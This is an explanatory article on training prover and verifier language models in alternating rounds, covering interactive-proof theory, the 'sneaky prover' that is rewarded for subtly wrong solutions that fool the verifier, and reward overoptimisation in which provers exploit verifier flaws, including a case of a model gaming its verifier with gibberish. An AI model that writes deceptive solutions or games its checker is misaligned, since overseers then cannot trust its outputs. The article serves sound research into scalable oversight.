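# Training a prover and a verifier against each other in rounds: overfitting, early stopping and co-adaptation

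## What a prover and a verifier are, and why they are trained together

Prover-verifier training is a machine-learning method that uses two models. The prover writes a solution to a problem, and the verifier, usually a much smaller model, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Researchers train the two in alternating rounds and hope to end with a verifier that is hard to fool and a prover whose work is easy to check. A characteristic weakness of the method is that each model may perform well only against the partner it trained with.

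The method is meant for cases where people use AI systems for work they could not easily do themselves, and someone still has to decide whether the result is right. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) give the example of a powerful system that can solve hard programming tasks, but in an inscrutable way. A weaker system that people trust could not write the code, but with some help it might be able to check the code against its specification.

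Making the strong model better at its task does not solve this problem and can make it worse. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a language model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and, late in training, became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them. A solution's legibility is how easily a reader can check it. Kirchner and colleagues proposed training the large model to write solutions that a small model can check, on the theory that people would find them easier to check too.

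### Completeness and soundness

The words "prover" and "verifier" come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, defined an interactive proof as an exchange of messages between two machines, a prover and a verifier, that ends with the verifier accepting or rejecting a claim. The prover has unlimited computing power but may be dishonest. The verifier is honest and can do only a modest amount of computing, though it can flip coins that the prover does not see.

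One of their examples shows how a weak machine can check a claim that it could not settle alone. The claim is that a number y is not a square modulo x, meaning that no square number leaves the remainder y when divided by x. Goldwasser and colleagues knew of no fast way to decide this for large x. So the verifier picks a random number z, secretly flips a coin to choose between z² and y·z², and sends the prover the chosen number modulo x. The prover must say which of the two it received. If the claim is true, z² is a square modulo x and y·z² is not, so a powerful enough prover can always tell them apart. If the claim is false, both are squares and look alike, so the prover can only guess. A false claim therefore has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of passing every round after n repetitions.

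Two conditions make such a protocol a proof. Completeness means that the verifier accepts true claims when the prover cooperates, and soundness means that no prover can get a false claim accepted. Hammond and Adam-Day write them with a small allowance for error. Let S be the set of inputs for which the right answer is "yes", p the prover, v the verifier, and ε and δ two small probabilities:

- Completeness: if x ∈ S, then v accepts with probability at least 1 − ε after interacting with p.
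- Soundness: if x ∉ S, then v rejects with probability at least 1 − δ after interacting with any prover p′.

Completeness requires only one cooperative prover, while soundness must hold against every possible prover, including those nobody has built yet. As Goldwasser and colleagues put it, the verifier "needs not to trust (or know the program of)" the prover. Much of the trouble with learned verifiers comes from having to handle every prover after training on examples from only a few.

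Kirchner and colleagues adapted the two conditions to language models. For a solution z to problem x, c(x, z) is its correctness (1 if the final answer is right, 0 if not) and v(x, z) is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. Completeness requires that the prover π satisfy c(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1 for every problem x. Soundness requires that v(x, π′(x)) = 0 whenever c(x, π′(x)) = 0, for every prover π′ of the same model family. They chose this narrower condition than the classical one because they reasoned that a verifier has to withstand only the kind of model from which one actually takes answers. Neural networks will not meet even this condition exactly, so in the experiments they settled for a prover that is usually right, a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions, and few false acceptances under a limited set of attacks.

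Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object to the completeness half of this definition because it requires the prover to be right about everything. Their version requires only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever that solution is correct. This seems the better definition, because a model that fails at some problems can still write checkable solutions to the rest.

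### The FindThePlus task

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned the idea into a game between two neural networks. One of their tasks, FindThePlus, illustrates the subject well. Each image is a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue pixels containing exactly one 3 × 3 plus sign, and the verifier must decide whether the plus is blue. The prover receives the whole image. The verifier can process only a small part of it and depends on the prover's message for where to look. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly, and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not the plus is blue.

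A sensible protocol emerged from these incentives. When the image contained a blue plus, the prover sent its location. When the plus was red, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find. The verifier looked at the patch it was sent, accepting in the first case and rejecting in the second. Completeness here means that for every image with a blue plus, some location makes the verifier accept, and soundness means that no location does so for an image without one. The verifier's narrow view is enough because inspecting one patch is much easier than searching the grid.

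Each message was a list of 32 numbers with no preset meaning, and the two networks had to learn during training to use it to convey a location. In the squares example, by contrast, mathematicians designed the protocol and proved that it works. No one has such a protocol for judging a maths solution in English, or for judging whether a program satisfies a loosely worded request. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore expect the approach to scale best if the verifier learns the protocol.

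That is also why the two models are trained together. A verifier that has seen only honest attempts has not been trained on solutions written to fool it, and a prover trained without a verifier is not rewarded for making its solutions easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues address both problems by giving one prover two roles. As the helpful prover, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as the sneaky prover, it is rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

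### How the two models learn

The verifier learns by supervised training, that is, from examples with known labels. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, did this with GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model, marked each solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer, and trained a verifier to predict that label. Such training typically reduces a loss of −log v on correct solutions and −log(1 − v) on incorrect ones, where v is the verifier's estimated probability that the solution is correct. This loss is largest for confident mistakes. The labels are imperfect, since some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still count as correct.

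The prover learns by reinforcement learning, which doesn't require example solutions to copy. The prover writes several solutions, each receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring solutions more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, whatever the reason for the score. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer" that extracts whatever increase in reward is available. If the verifier overrates some turn of phrase, the prover is likely to learn to use it eventually.

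To limit this, researchers usually add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting point. In the formulation of another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

where r(x, y) is the learned score of response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model, often the one from which training began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over responses that π produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it becomes large when π often produces things that π₀ would almost never have produced. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the statistical reason for the penalty: it keeps the model near the region where the reward model had its training, and where its scores therefore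 deserve some trust.

β sets how strongly the penalty restrains the prover. In the exact solution to this objective, the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is its score. Kim and Lee set β to 0.001. At that value, the exact solution would favour a response scoring one point higher by a factor of e^1000, so the penalty would hardly restrain the prover. Kirchner and colleagues also describe their penalty as small. In these experiments, then, the prover probably stays near its starting point in large part because training is short.

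A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Researchers usually guard against this by setting some examples aside and using them only for measurement. If results on the training examples keep improving while results on the held-out ones get worse, they stop training, which is called early stopping. Cobbe and colleagues saw clear overfitting when they trained the model that wrote their solutions. They gave it 100 attempts at each test problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. The count peaked within the first few passes through the training data and then fell, because the model had become overconfident and its attempts too similar. They stopped training after two passes.

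### Why held-out data helps less here

Held-out data works when it resembles the data the model will be used on later. This assumption fails when a prover and a verifier are trained together, because the verifier trains on solutions written by provers and the prover trains on the verifier's scores. Training either one therefore changes the distribution of the other's data.

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of the incorrect solutions in a held-out set. That figure is an average over the mistakes the current prover makes. If we reward the prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, training makes those solutions more probable, and they might soon make up most of the prover's output. The verifier would then wrongly accept far more than 1% of the prover's incorrect solutions, even though it has not changed, because the 1% was accurate only for the earlier prover.

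As a precaution, Kirchner and colleagues randomly divided their problems into two halves and trained the prover on one and the verifier on the other. Kim and Lee did the same, with about 8,000 problems in each half. This guards against a verifier that has merely memorised the answers to the prover's training problems. But the solutions still come from the same prover, so even on new problems they carry its writing habits. Testing whether a verifier really checks solutions requires solutions from a prover that had no part in its training. Likewise, a different judge is needed to test whether a prover's solutions are really checkable.

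There is a further difficulty on the prover's side. Lambert separates overfitting in the strict sense, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, from overoptimisation, where the model really does get better at earning the score, on new examples too, but the score has stopped tracking what people wanted. Held-out problems that the same verifier grades would show nothing wrong in the second case. (Much of the literature calls both things overfitting, and for a prover that has fitted itself to one verifier's mistakes the looser usage is natural enough.)

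### Three ways the pair can fail

**The prover overfits the verifier.** Its solutions come to exploit the verifier's particular mistakes. This can happen even without reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues had their verifier pick the best of many solutions to each problem, and results improved up to 400 candidates, then got worse. They took this as a sign that the wider search was finding solutions the verifier wrongly scored highly. The model that wrote those solutions had never been trained against the verifier, and a prover trained against it searches much harder. Anyone who has the true answers can detect this failure, because the verifier score rises while accuracy falls.

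A verifier overfits the prover when it learns to recognise which prover wrote a solution, or the mistakes that prover usually makes, instead of learning to find errors. Anil and colleagues call a feature that reveals the answer in this way the prover's "tell". The risk is clear when one prover plays both a helpful and a sneaky role. The helpful solutions are mostly correct and the sneaky ones mostly incorrect, so if they differ in style, the verifier can predict correctness from style alone. Cobbe and colleagues suspected a milder problem in their own verifiers, which were trained without a sneaky prover. Small verifiers did surprisingly well at judging a large model's solutions, perhaps because they relied on coarse rules of thumb that suited that model. Testing the verifier on an unfamiliar prover can expose overfitting that comparison with the true answers misses on familiar provers, where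 its judgements are accurate.

Co-adaptation in the full sense means that each model fits the other's habits until they share a private convention. This could happen in FindThePlus if the prover, like the verifier, were rewarded for correct answers. The prover sees the whole image, so it can work out the colour of the plus by itself. It could then point to any blue patch for "yes" and any red patch for "no", and the verifier would always answer correctly without ever inspecting a plus. The pair would do just as well on new images, so testing on held-out images would not reveal the problem. This prover would also fail with a verifier from another pair that had learned to look for a plus, because the patches it points to would not contain one. Anil and colleagues trained cooperative pairs like this and found the verifiers easy to deceive.

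## One round of training, step by step

Kirchner and colleagues train the verifier first in each round and the prover second. A round runs as follows:

1. Take a fresh copy of a small language model and train it as the verifier, on solutions from the original prover and from the trained provers of earlier rounds.
2. Freeze the verifier, and take a fresh copy of a large language model as the prover.
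3. Pick a problem, pick the helpful or the sneaky role at random, and have the prover write a batch of solutions in that role.
4. Check each solution's final answer, score each solution with the verifier, and compute a reward from the two.
5. Update the prover by reinforcement learning, and return to step 3 until the round ends.
6. Add solutions from the newly trained prover to the verifier's training data, and begin the next round at step 1.

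The first round, round 0, has no earlier provers to draw on, so the verifier trains only on the original prover's attempts. The incorrect solutions are that prover's ordinary mistakes.

### The problems and the models

The problems come from GSM8K, which has 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. According to Cobbe and colleagues, each takes two to eight steps of elementary calculation. To study the training dynamics without running short of data, Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 problems generated and validated with ChatGPT. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a similar method, in which GPT-3.5 wrote a whole dataset of such problems. Some of the added problems probably have wrong answers, but verifiers trained on real problems and verifiers trained on synthetic ones did not differ significantly in test accuracy. After the random split, the prover and the verifier each have a little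 over 50,000 problems.

A program checks each final answer against the known one. Nothing in the training loop checks the reasoning except the verifier.

Both models belong to the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, pretraining, the initial training on text, used about a thousandth as much compute for the verifier as for the prover. Both began with light training on mathematical writing, including human-written proofs and derivations, so the prover's solutions were fairly readable from the start.

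### The verifier's loss

The verifier gives each solution z to problem x a score V(x, z), which can be any real number. (The capital letter distinguishes it from the theoretical score v, which lies between 0 and 1.) Training compares two solutions to the same problem, z₁ and z₂, and minimises

L = −E[ log σ( s · (V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)) ) ] + λ · E[ V(x, z)² ]

Here E is an average over problems and solutions, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The sign of c(x, z₁) − c(x, z₂) is s, where c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. So s is +1 if only z₁ is correct, −1 if only z₂ is correct, and 0 if both are correct or both are incorrect. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. The published formula omits the minus sign from the first term, but the sign is needed because the text describes L as a quantity to minimise. The loss that Kirchner and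 colleagues cite as the basis for theirs, from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), includes it.

The first term uses the standard Bradley–Terry model, which treats σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)) as the probability that z₁ is the better solution. If z₁ is correct, z₂ is incorrect and the verifier scores z₁ 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores z₁ 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. When both solutions are correct or both are incorrect, the term is constant whatever the scores are, so comparing them does not train the verifier.

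This term depends only on differences between scores for the same problem, so adding 10 to the score of every solution to one problem and subtracting 3 from every score for another would not change it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this freedom makes it meaningless to compare scores from separately trained reward models, and they add a penalty to remove it. The second term of L also removes it, because shifting a problem's scores to have a mean of zero minimises their average square. Eisenstein and colleagues penalise the squared sum of the two scores in a pair, which is zero for scores of 5 and −5. Kirchner and colleagues penalise the square of each score, so their version also discourages large gaps between the scores of correct and incorrect solutions.

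The choice of a pairwise loss does not seem to matter much. In preliminary experiments, the team found the pairwise loss and the ordinary loss on single solutions interchangeable in their effect on the overall dynamics, and chose the pairwise loss for engineering convenience. Kim and Lee used the ordinary loss in their reproduction.

### One prover, two roles

The helpful and sneaky provers are a single network with two prompts. Both prompts ask for a detailed explanation of every step, followed by a numerical answer. The sneaky prompt also asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing out the flaw. Because the two roles share all their weights, what the network learns in one role can affect how it writes in the other.

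The sneaky prover does not see the correct answer, so it has to avoid that answer without help. Kim and Lee found that training their smaller models this way was too slow, so they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer.

The prover learns by proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much one update can change the model. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) sets it out, PPO maximises

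E[ min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

where ρ is the probability of an output under the updated model divided by its probability before the update, and A (the advantage) is how much better the output did than expected. The clip function replaces ρ with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small constant. If an output did well, the model gains by making it more probable, but only until ρ reaches 1 + ε. PPO therefore controls the size of each step, while the small KL penalty limits the total drift over many steps.

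### The reward, with an example

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards, and the one that did most for legibility was what they call the Signed Relative Convincingness (SRC) reward. The other two are the verifier score alone and a reward that puts correctness before convincingness. To compute the SRC reward, take a batch of solutions that the prover wrote for one problem in one role, and subtract the batch's average score from each:

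V′(x, zᵢ) = V(x, zᵢ) − (average of V(x, zⱼ) over the batch)

The reward is then

- (2c − 1) · (2h − 1) · V′(x, zᵢ) if V′(x, zᵢ) > 0
- −1 otherwise

where c is again the correctness of the solution, and h is 1 in the helpful role and 0 in the sneaky role. Each bracket equals +1 or −1. Their product is +1 when the solution suits the role, that is, when it is correct from the helpful prover or incorrect from the sneaky prover, and −1 when it does not.

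In this example, the prover writes four solutions to the problem "Mia buys 4 packs of 6 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many does she have left?" The correct answer is 19. Solution A shows the multiplication and subtraction and gets 19. Solution B looks just as tidy but has a subtraction error and gets 17. Solution C gives 19 with almost no working, and solution D is rambling and gets 34. The verifier scores them 2.0, 1.2, −0.4 and −0.8, an average of 0.5.

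| Solution | Correct? | V | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 2.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| B | no | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| C | yes | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1 | −1 |
| D | no | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1 | −1 |

(In real training each role has its own batch and its own average. Using the same four solutions for both makes the effect of the role easier to see.)

PPO updates the network based on how far a reward is from the expected reward, so a negative reward does not always make a solution less likely. The column averages, −0.3 for the helpful role and −0.7 for the sneaky role, can serve as rough estimates of the expected reward. In the helpful role, A is 1.8 above the average and the other three solutions are below it. In the sneaky role, B is 1.4 above the average and the others are below it. Training would make the network more likely to write solutions like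 A when the prompt asks for help and like B when it asks for a flaw.

Under this formula, adding 10 to all four scores would leave every reward unchanged, so centring the verifier's scores at zero does not in itself affect the reward. Centring matters only when someone compares or averages scores across problems. The penalty that centres the scores can still affect the reward, because it also narrows the gaps between them. In any batch, at least one solution scores at or below the average and gets a reward of −1, however good it is. Even when every solution is correct and the verifier rates them all highly, the prover still gains by sounding more convincing than its own other attempts.

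The table also shows a departure from the theory behind the method. Kirchner and colleagues proved a theorem about an idealised Stackelberg game, in which the verifier commits to its scores first and the prover then plays its best response. Training the verifier first is modelled on this order. If the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, an equilibrium of the game gives exactly the completeness and soundness described earlier. But the proof requires that a solution that suits the prover's role always earn more than one that does not. In the table, the helpful prover earns −1 for C, which is correct, and −0.7 for B, which is wrong. The team deliberately broke the condition to prioritise convincingness over the role, because they found that this helped training converge. The theorem therefore motivates the algorithm but does not guarantee its results. Even if the condition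 held, there would be no guarantee, because real networks cannot represent every function and training may never reach an equilibrium.

### What passes to the next round

Both models start each round from their original weights, and only the mixture of solutions in the verifier's training data changes from one round to the next. The round 3 verifier, for example, gets the same amount of training as the round 2 verifier, but on different data.

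The mixture draws solutions from the original prover and from the prover of each earlier round, with equal shares for the earlier rounds. Each source contributes as many correct solutions as incorrect ones. The number of solutions per problem stays fixed, so solutions from new provers replace some of the old ones. The team's main tuning was of the mixture's proportions, for SRC training at only one verifier size.

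The helpful prover is reset each round, so if it does better in round 4 than in round 1, the improvement can't come from three earlier rounds of practice. Either its verifier gave it a better signal or its round lasted longer. In the main experiment, later rounds did last longer, because the team ended each round when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Some of the improvement across rounds may therefore come from more training steps.

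### How scores and accuracy move

Within a round, the verifier's scores rise steadily for both the helpful and the sneaky prover. The sneaky prover's accuracy falls, eventually to below 10%, as it learns to give wrong answers consistently. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rises, then drops slightly towards the end of the round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this drop occurs because the two roles share weights, so the same network is also learning to write wrong solutions. Kim and Lee saw the same late decline when they reproduced the game with Llama-2-7b as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier.

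Across rounds, the sneaky prover needs more and more steps to find incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a shorter account of the same study, explains that once the verifier has trained on the sneaky prover's successful tricks, those tricks no longer work and the next prover has to find others. In Kim and Lee's reproduction, the sneaky prover of round 4 never caught up with the helpful prover in eight passes through the data, and they stopped there. A longer search doesn't by itself prove that the verifier is better, because the sneaky prover shares its weights with the helpful one, which could also slow it down. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers to test whether the verifier had improved.

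The sneaky prover's mistakes also change. OpenAI shows two of its answers to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, its arithmetic was right, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three. A reader can spot the first error without looking at the problem but has to check the problem to find the second. These two samples were hand-picked, so they can only illustrate the trend.

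These dynamics stayed much the same when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but changed when the gap was much larger or disappeared. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote repetitive near-nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not grow more robust from round to round. One explanation the team offers is that a prover of similar ability can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes. They could not rule out that poorly chosen settings may have caused the problems at either extreme.

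### The legibility tax

The helpful prover ends up more accurate than it began, but less accurate than a prover trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. The term adapts the "performance tax" from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) by Jan Leike, later one of their co-authors. Leike defines it as the amount by which an aligned model scores below the unaligned model on some ability. He also suggests measuring it as the extra computation the aligned model needs at inference to make up the loss.

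Kim and Lee read the original result as about 60% accuracy with the prover-verifier game, against 80% with training for correctness alone. OpenAI says the game achieves half the improvement of training for correctness alone, which matches those figures if the prover started at around 40%. The loss in accuracy was much larger in Kim and Lee's own reproduction. Their starting model solved 9.6% of test problems. Training for correctness raised this to 57.0%, but the game raised it only to 22.3%, about a quarter of the gain. They used far smaller models and changed several details of the method, so their result is weak evidence of how much accuracy a large model would lose. It does suggest that the loss can vary a lot with the set-up.

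The comparison also has a problem. The correctness-only prover grew less readable as training went on, so Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped it earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to check. They acknowledge this and say they know of no principled way to choose the stopping point. A fairer test would compare the two methods at equal legibility, where the accuracy gap might be smaller or might even favour the game. The 20-point figure is the accuracy given up for legibility, measured against a prover whose solutions people struggled to judge.

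A separate question is whether making a model more legible must reduce its accuracy. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models the opening parts of solutions by 12 stronger models and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. Reasoning from the more accurate strong models tended to help less, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness to weak models. Since the 12 models differ in many other ways, the correlation cannot show how much accuracy any one of them would lose by becoming more legible.

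Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained small models on 40 reasoning tasks and measured whether a second model reached the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. Training for correct answers lowered this measure on 17 of the tasks. When they rewarded the measure directly, along with a measure of how much the model's answer depended on its reasoning, accuracy roughly matched that of training for correct answers alone. But this is a weaker property than the one Kirchner and colleagues wanted. Reasoning that leads a reader clearly to a wrong answer can score perfectly, and no sneaky prover tests the second model.

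Kirchner and colleagues thought their design might overstate the tax, because it makes the prover solve the problem and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable argument. Kim and Lee built such a system, with a fixed solver and a "translator" that rewrites the solver's work while keeping its answer. The game trains only the translator. Accuracy was 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. Kim and Lee observed that the translated solutions became shorter and better structured over the rounds, but they did not test whether people found them easier to check. There is still a tax on Leike's second measure, because every answer now requires two models to write a solution.

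## How the prover overfits its verifier

Overoptimisation sets in gradually. Early in training, much of the gain in the verifier's score reflects better solutions, because the verifier has learned some of what correct solutions look like. Later, more of the gain comes from solutions that the verifier scores too highly, and eventually real quality falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

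Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate two effects that are easy to run together. One is selection on noise. Suppose a solution's score is its true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. A solution that scores s then has an expected true quality of

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, a solution that scores 4 has a true quality of 2 on average. The score is too high, but a higher score still means a better solution on average, so this kind of noise can't make true quality fall.

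The fall needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to the prover moving outside the region where the reward model was trained. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better no matter how long the answer gets. A model trained against it will then keep adding text after the additions have stopped helping.

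### The curve of true reward against distance

To see the fall, one has to know the true quality of every response, and human labels are expensive. So Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, on which they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model with PPO against each of the smaller models and tracked what the large one made of the results. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

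R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here R(d) is the gain over the starting model, d measures how far training has moved the model, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are fitted constants. α is the gain at d = 1, and β sets how quickly the benefit of further movement shrinks.

The peak follows by differentiation. R′(d) = α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so

d* = e^(α/β − 1) and R(d*) = β · d*

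The second derivative, −β/d, is negative, so this point is a maximum. The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak distance.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4 (numbers invented for illustration), the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. By d = 12.2 the model is no better than when it started. If β is 0.3 instead, the gain peaks at 3.1 when d = 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106. Cutting β by a quarter thus lets the model move about five times as far, measured in KL, before the gain starts to fall.

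The formula also implies that, at c times the peak distance, the gain is c(1 − log c) times its maximum, whatever α and β are. The gain is therefore 11% below its maximum at 1.5 times the peak distance and 39% below it at twice the peak distance.

I would not lean too hard on the exact form.

 

The rise and fall is better supported than any one equation for it. The curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right. *Best-of-n* selection, where the reward model picks the best of n responses, needs a different formula, d(α − βd). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the original curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but a simple quadratic in d did about as well.

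Larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so the true reward peaked later and higher. The size of the model being trained mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both peaked at nearly the same distance. A KL penalty made the model stop moving away from its starting point sooner, but it did not improve the true reward at any given distance. They warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their settings.

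More training data for the reward model also helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(K, log M), where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more divergence adds nothing. In the paper's experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak reward was close to linear in √log M, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. The experiments tested best-of-n selection and an idealised form of KL-penalised training, so the result still needs checking with PPO.

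### Rewarding the score alone

Kirchner and colleagues ran a version of their game, which they call iterative goodharting, that isolates overoptimisation. The prover has no helpful or sneaky role, and its reward is the verifier's score, V(x, z). Nothing in this reward favours wrong answers, yet the prover's accuracy eventually collapses. The team ended each round once accuracy fell below 20%. They then mixed equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from checkpoints throughout the round into the next verifier's training data.

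They repeated this with verifiers whose pretraining compute ranged from a ten-thousandth of the prover's to the same amount. The collapse generally came later in later rounds, though the verifier size with a thousandth of the prover's compute showed some deterioration. Verifiers with between about three thousandths and a hundredth gained the most. Up to a hundredth, larger verifiers also needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer break them within 8,000 training steps.

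The verifier trained on the same number of solutions per problem in every round, so more data cannot explain the delay. The likelier cause is that the new data included solutions the previous verifier had overrated. A toy experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) shows how much the choice of training data can matter. A simple learned verifier scored short arithmetic programs from surface features, and running the programs provided the correct labels. Adding 150 labels for programs the verifier had selected improved its robustness slightly more than adding 1,500 labels for random programs.

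Gao and colleagues had predicted a benefit from repeated rounds by a different route. If a model covers a total distance d in k equal stretches, with a new reward model for each and unchanged α and β, the gains add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is βd log k more than a single round gives. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that overoptimisation does tend to shrink over rounds, with a little left after four. But the formula does not describe Kirchner and colleagues' runs, where the prover covers the whole distance afresh in every round. A later collapse there points to a better verifier.

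A verifier that is harder to fool does not necessarily make the prover's solutions easier for people to check. When the team showed contractors solutions from three rounds of iterative goodharting, their accuracy did not change significantly. This is weak evidence of no effect, because it comes from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have distorted the trend. The verifier was also about a thousandth of the prover's size, and this kind of training worked less well with verifiers that small.

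In the two-role game, the helpful prover loses reward when it writes a convincing wrong solution, which should protect it from the same collapse. Its writing style can still overfit, because among correct solutions training favours those whose phrasing the verifier overrates. Measuring accuracy would not reveal this.

### Verifiers that are too small or too large

In the two-role game, a prover trained against the smallest verifier, which had a ten-thousandth of its compute, could produce nonsense. In one first-round sample, the prover was solving a problem about the ages of Aliya, Shawna and Shawna's father. It wrote many sentences about defining useful concepts and notations, turned the ages into dollars, multiplied 3 by 5 to get 190, and answered 385 instead of 45. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this weak may be unable to check solutions. It presumably rewarded text that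 looked like a careful explanation, so the prover wrote a lot of it.

At the other extreme, the verifier equal to the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover this similar to its verifier can simulate the verifier's mistakes. If so, training the next verifier on the old tricks helps little, because the next prover finds new ones just as easily.

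This is compatible with the results of Gao and colleagues, who measured a single round. They found that overoptimisation kept shrinking as reward models grew, up to their largest, which had more than twice as many parameters as the model being trained. A verifier can be strong in one round and still fail to improve over several. Larger verifiers did lead to higher peak accuracy in the iterative goodharting runs.

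It is also unclear whether the verifier's size matters relative to the prover or in absolute terms. Kirchner and colleagues kept the prover fixed and changed only the verifier, so its relative and absolute size changed together. The small effect of policy size in Gao and colleagues' experiments suggests that the verifier's absolute ability may matter more, at least for weak verifiers. A preliminary test by Kim and Lee also suggests this. They saw little improvement in legibility when they used a verifier of 0.5 billion parameters with a model of 7 billion. The verifier was one-fourteenth the size of the model, which is not a tiny fraction, but a model with only 0.5 billion parameters may be bad at maths. Training provers of several sizes against one verifier would help to settle the question.

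Poor settings could also explain the failures at both extremes, since the team tuned the data mixture only for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. Poor tuning is a weaker explanation for the deterioration in iterative goodharting, which occurred at that verifier size.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments show that a verifier can improve on a fixed test yet become worse to train against. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learned maths by reinforcement learning. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and a learned verifier with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked the answers the program rejected. Fine-tuning this verifier raised its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62.

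After about 450 training iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply while the reward from GPT-4o, the reference judge, fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. This verifier's task was easier than that of Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers, because it was given the correct answer and only had to classify whether the model's answer matched it.

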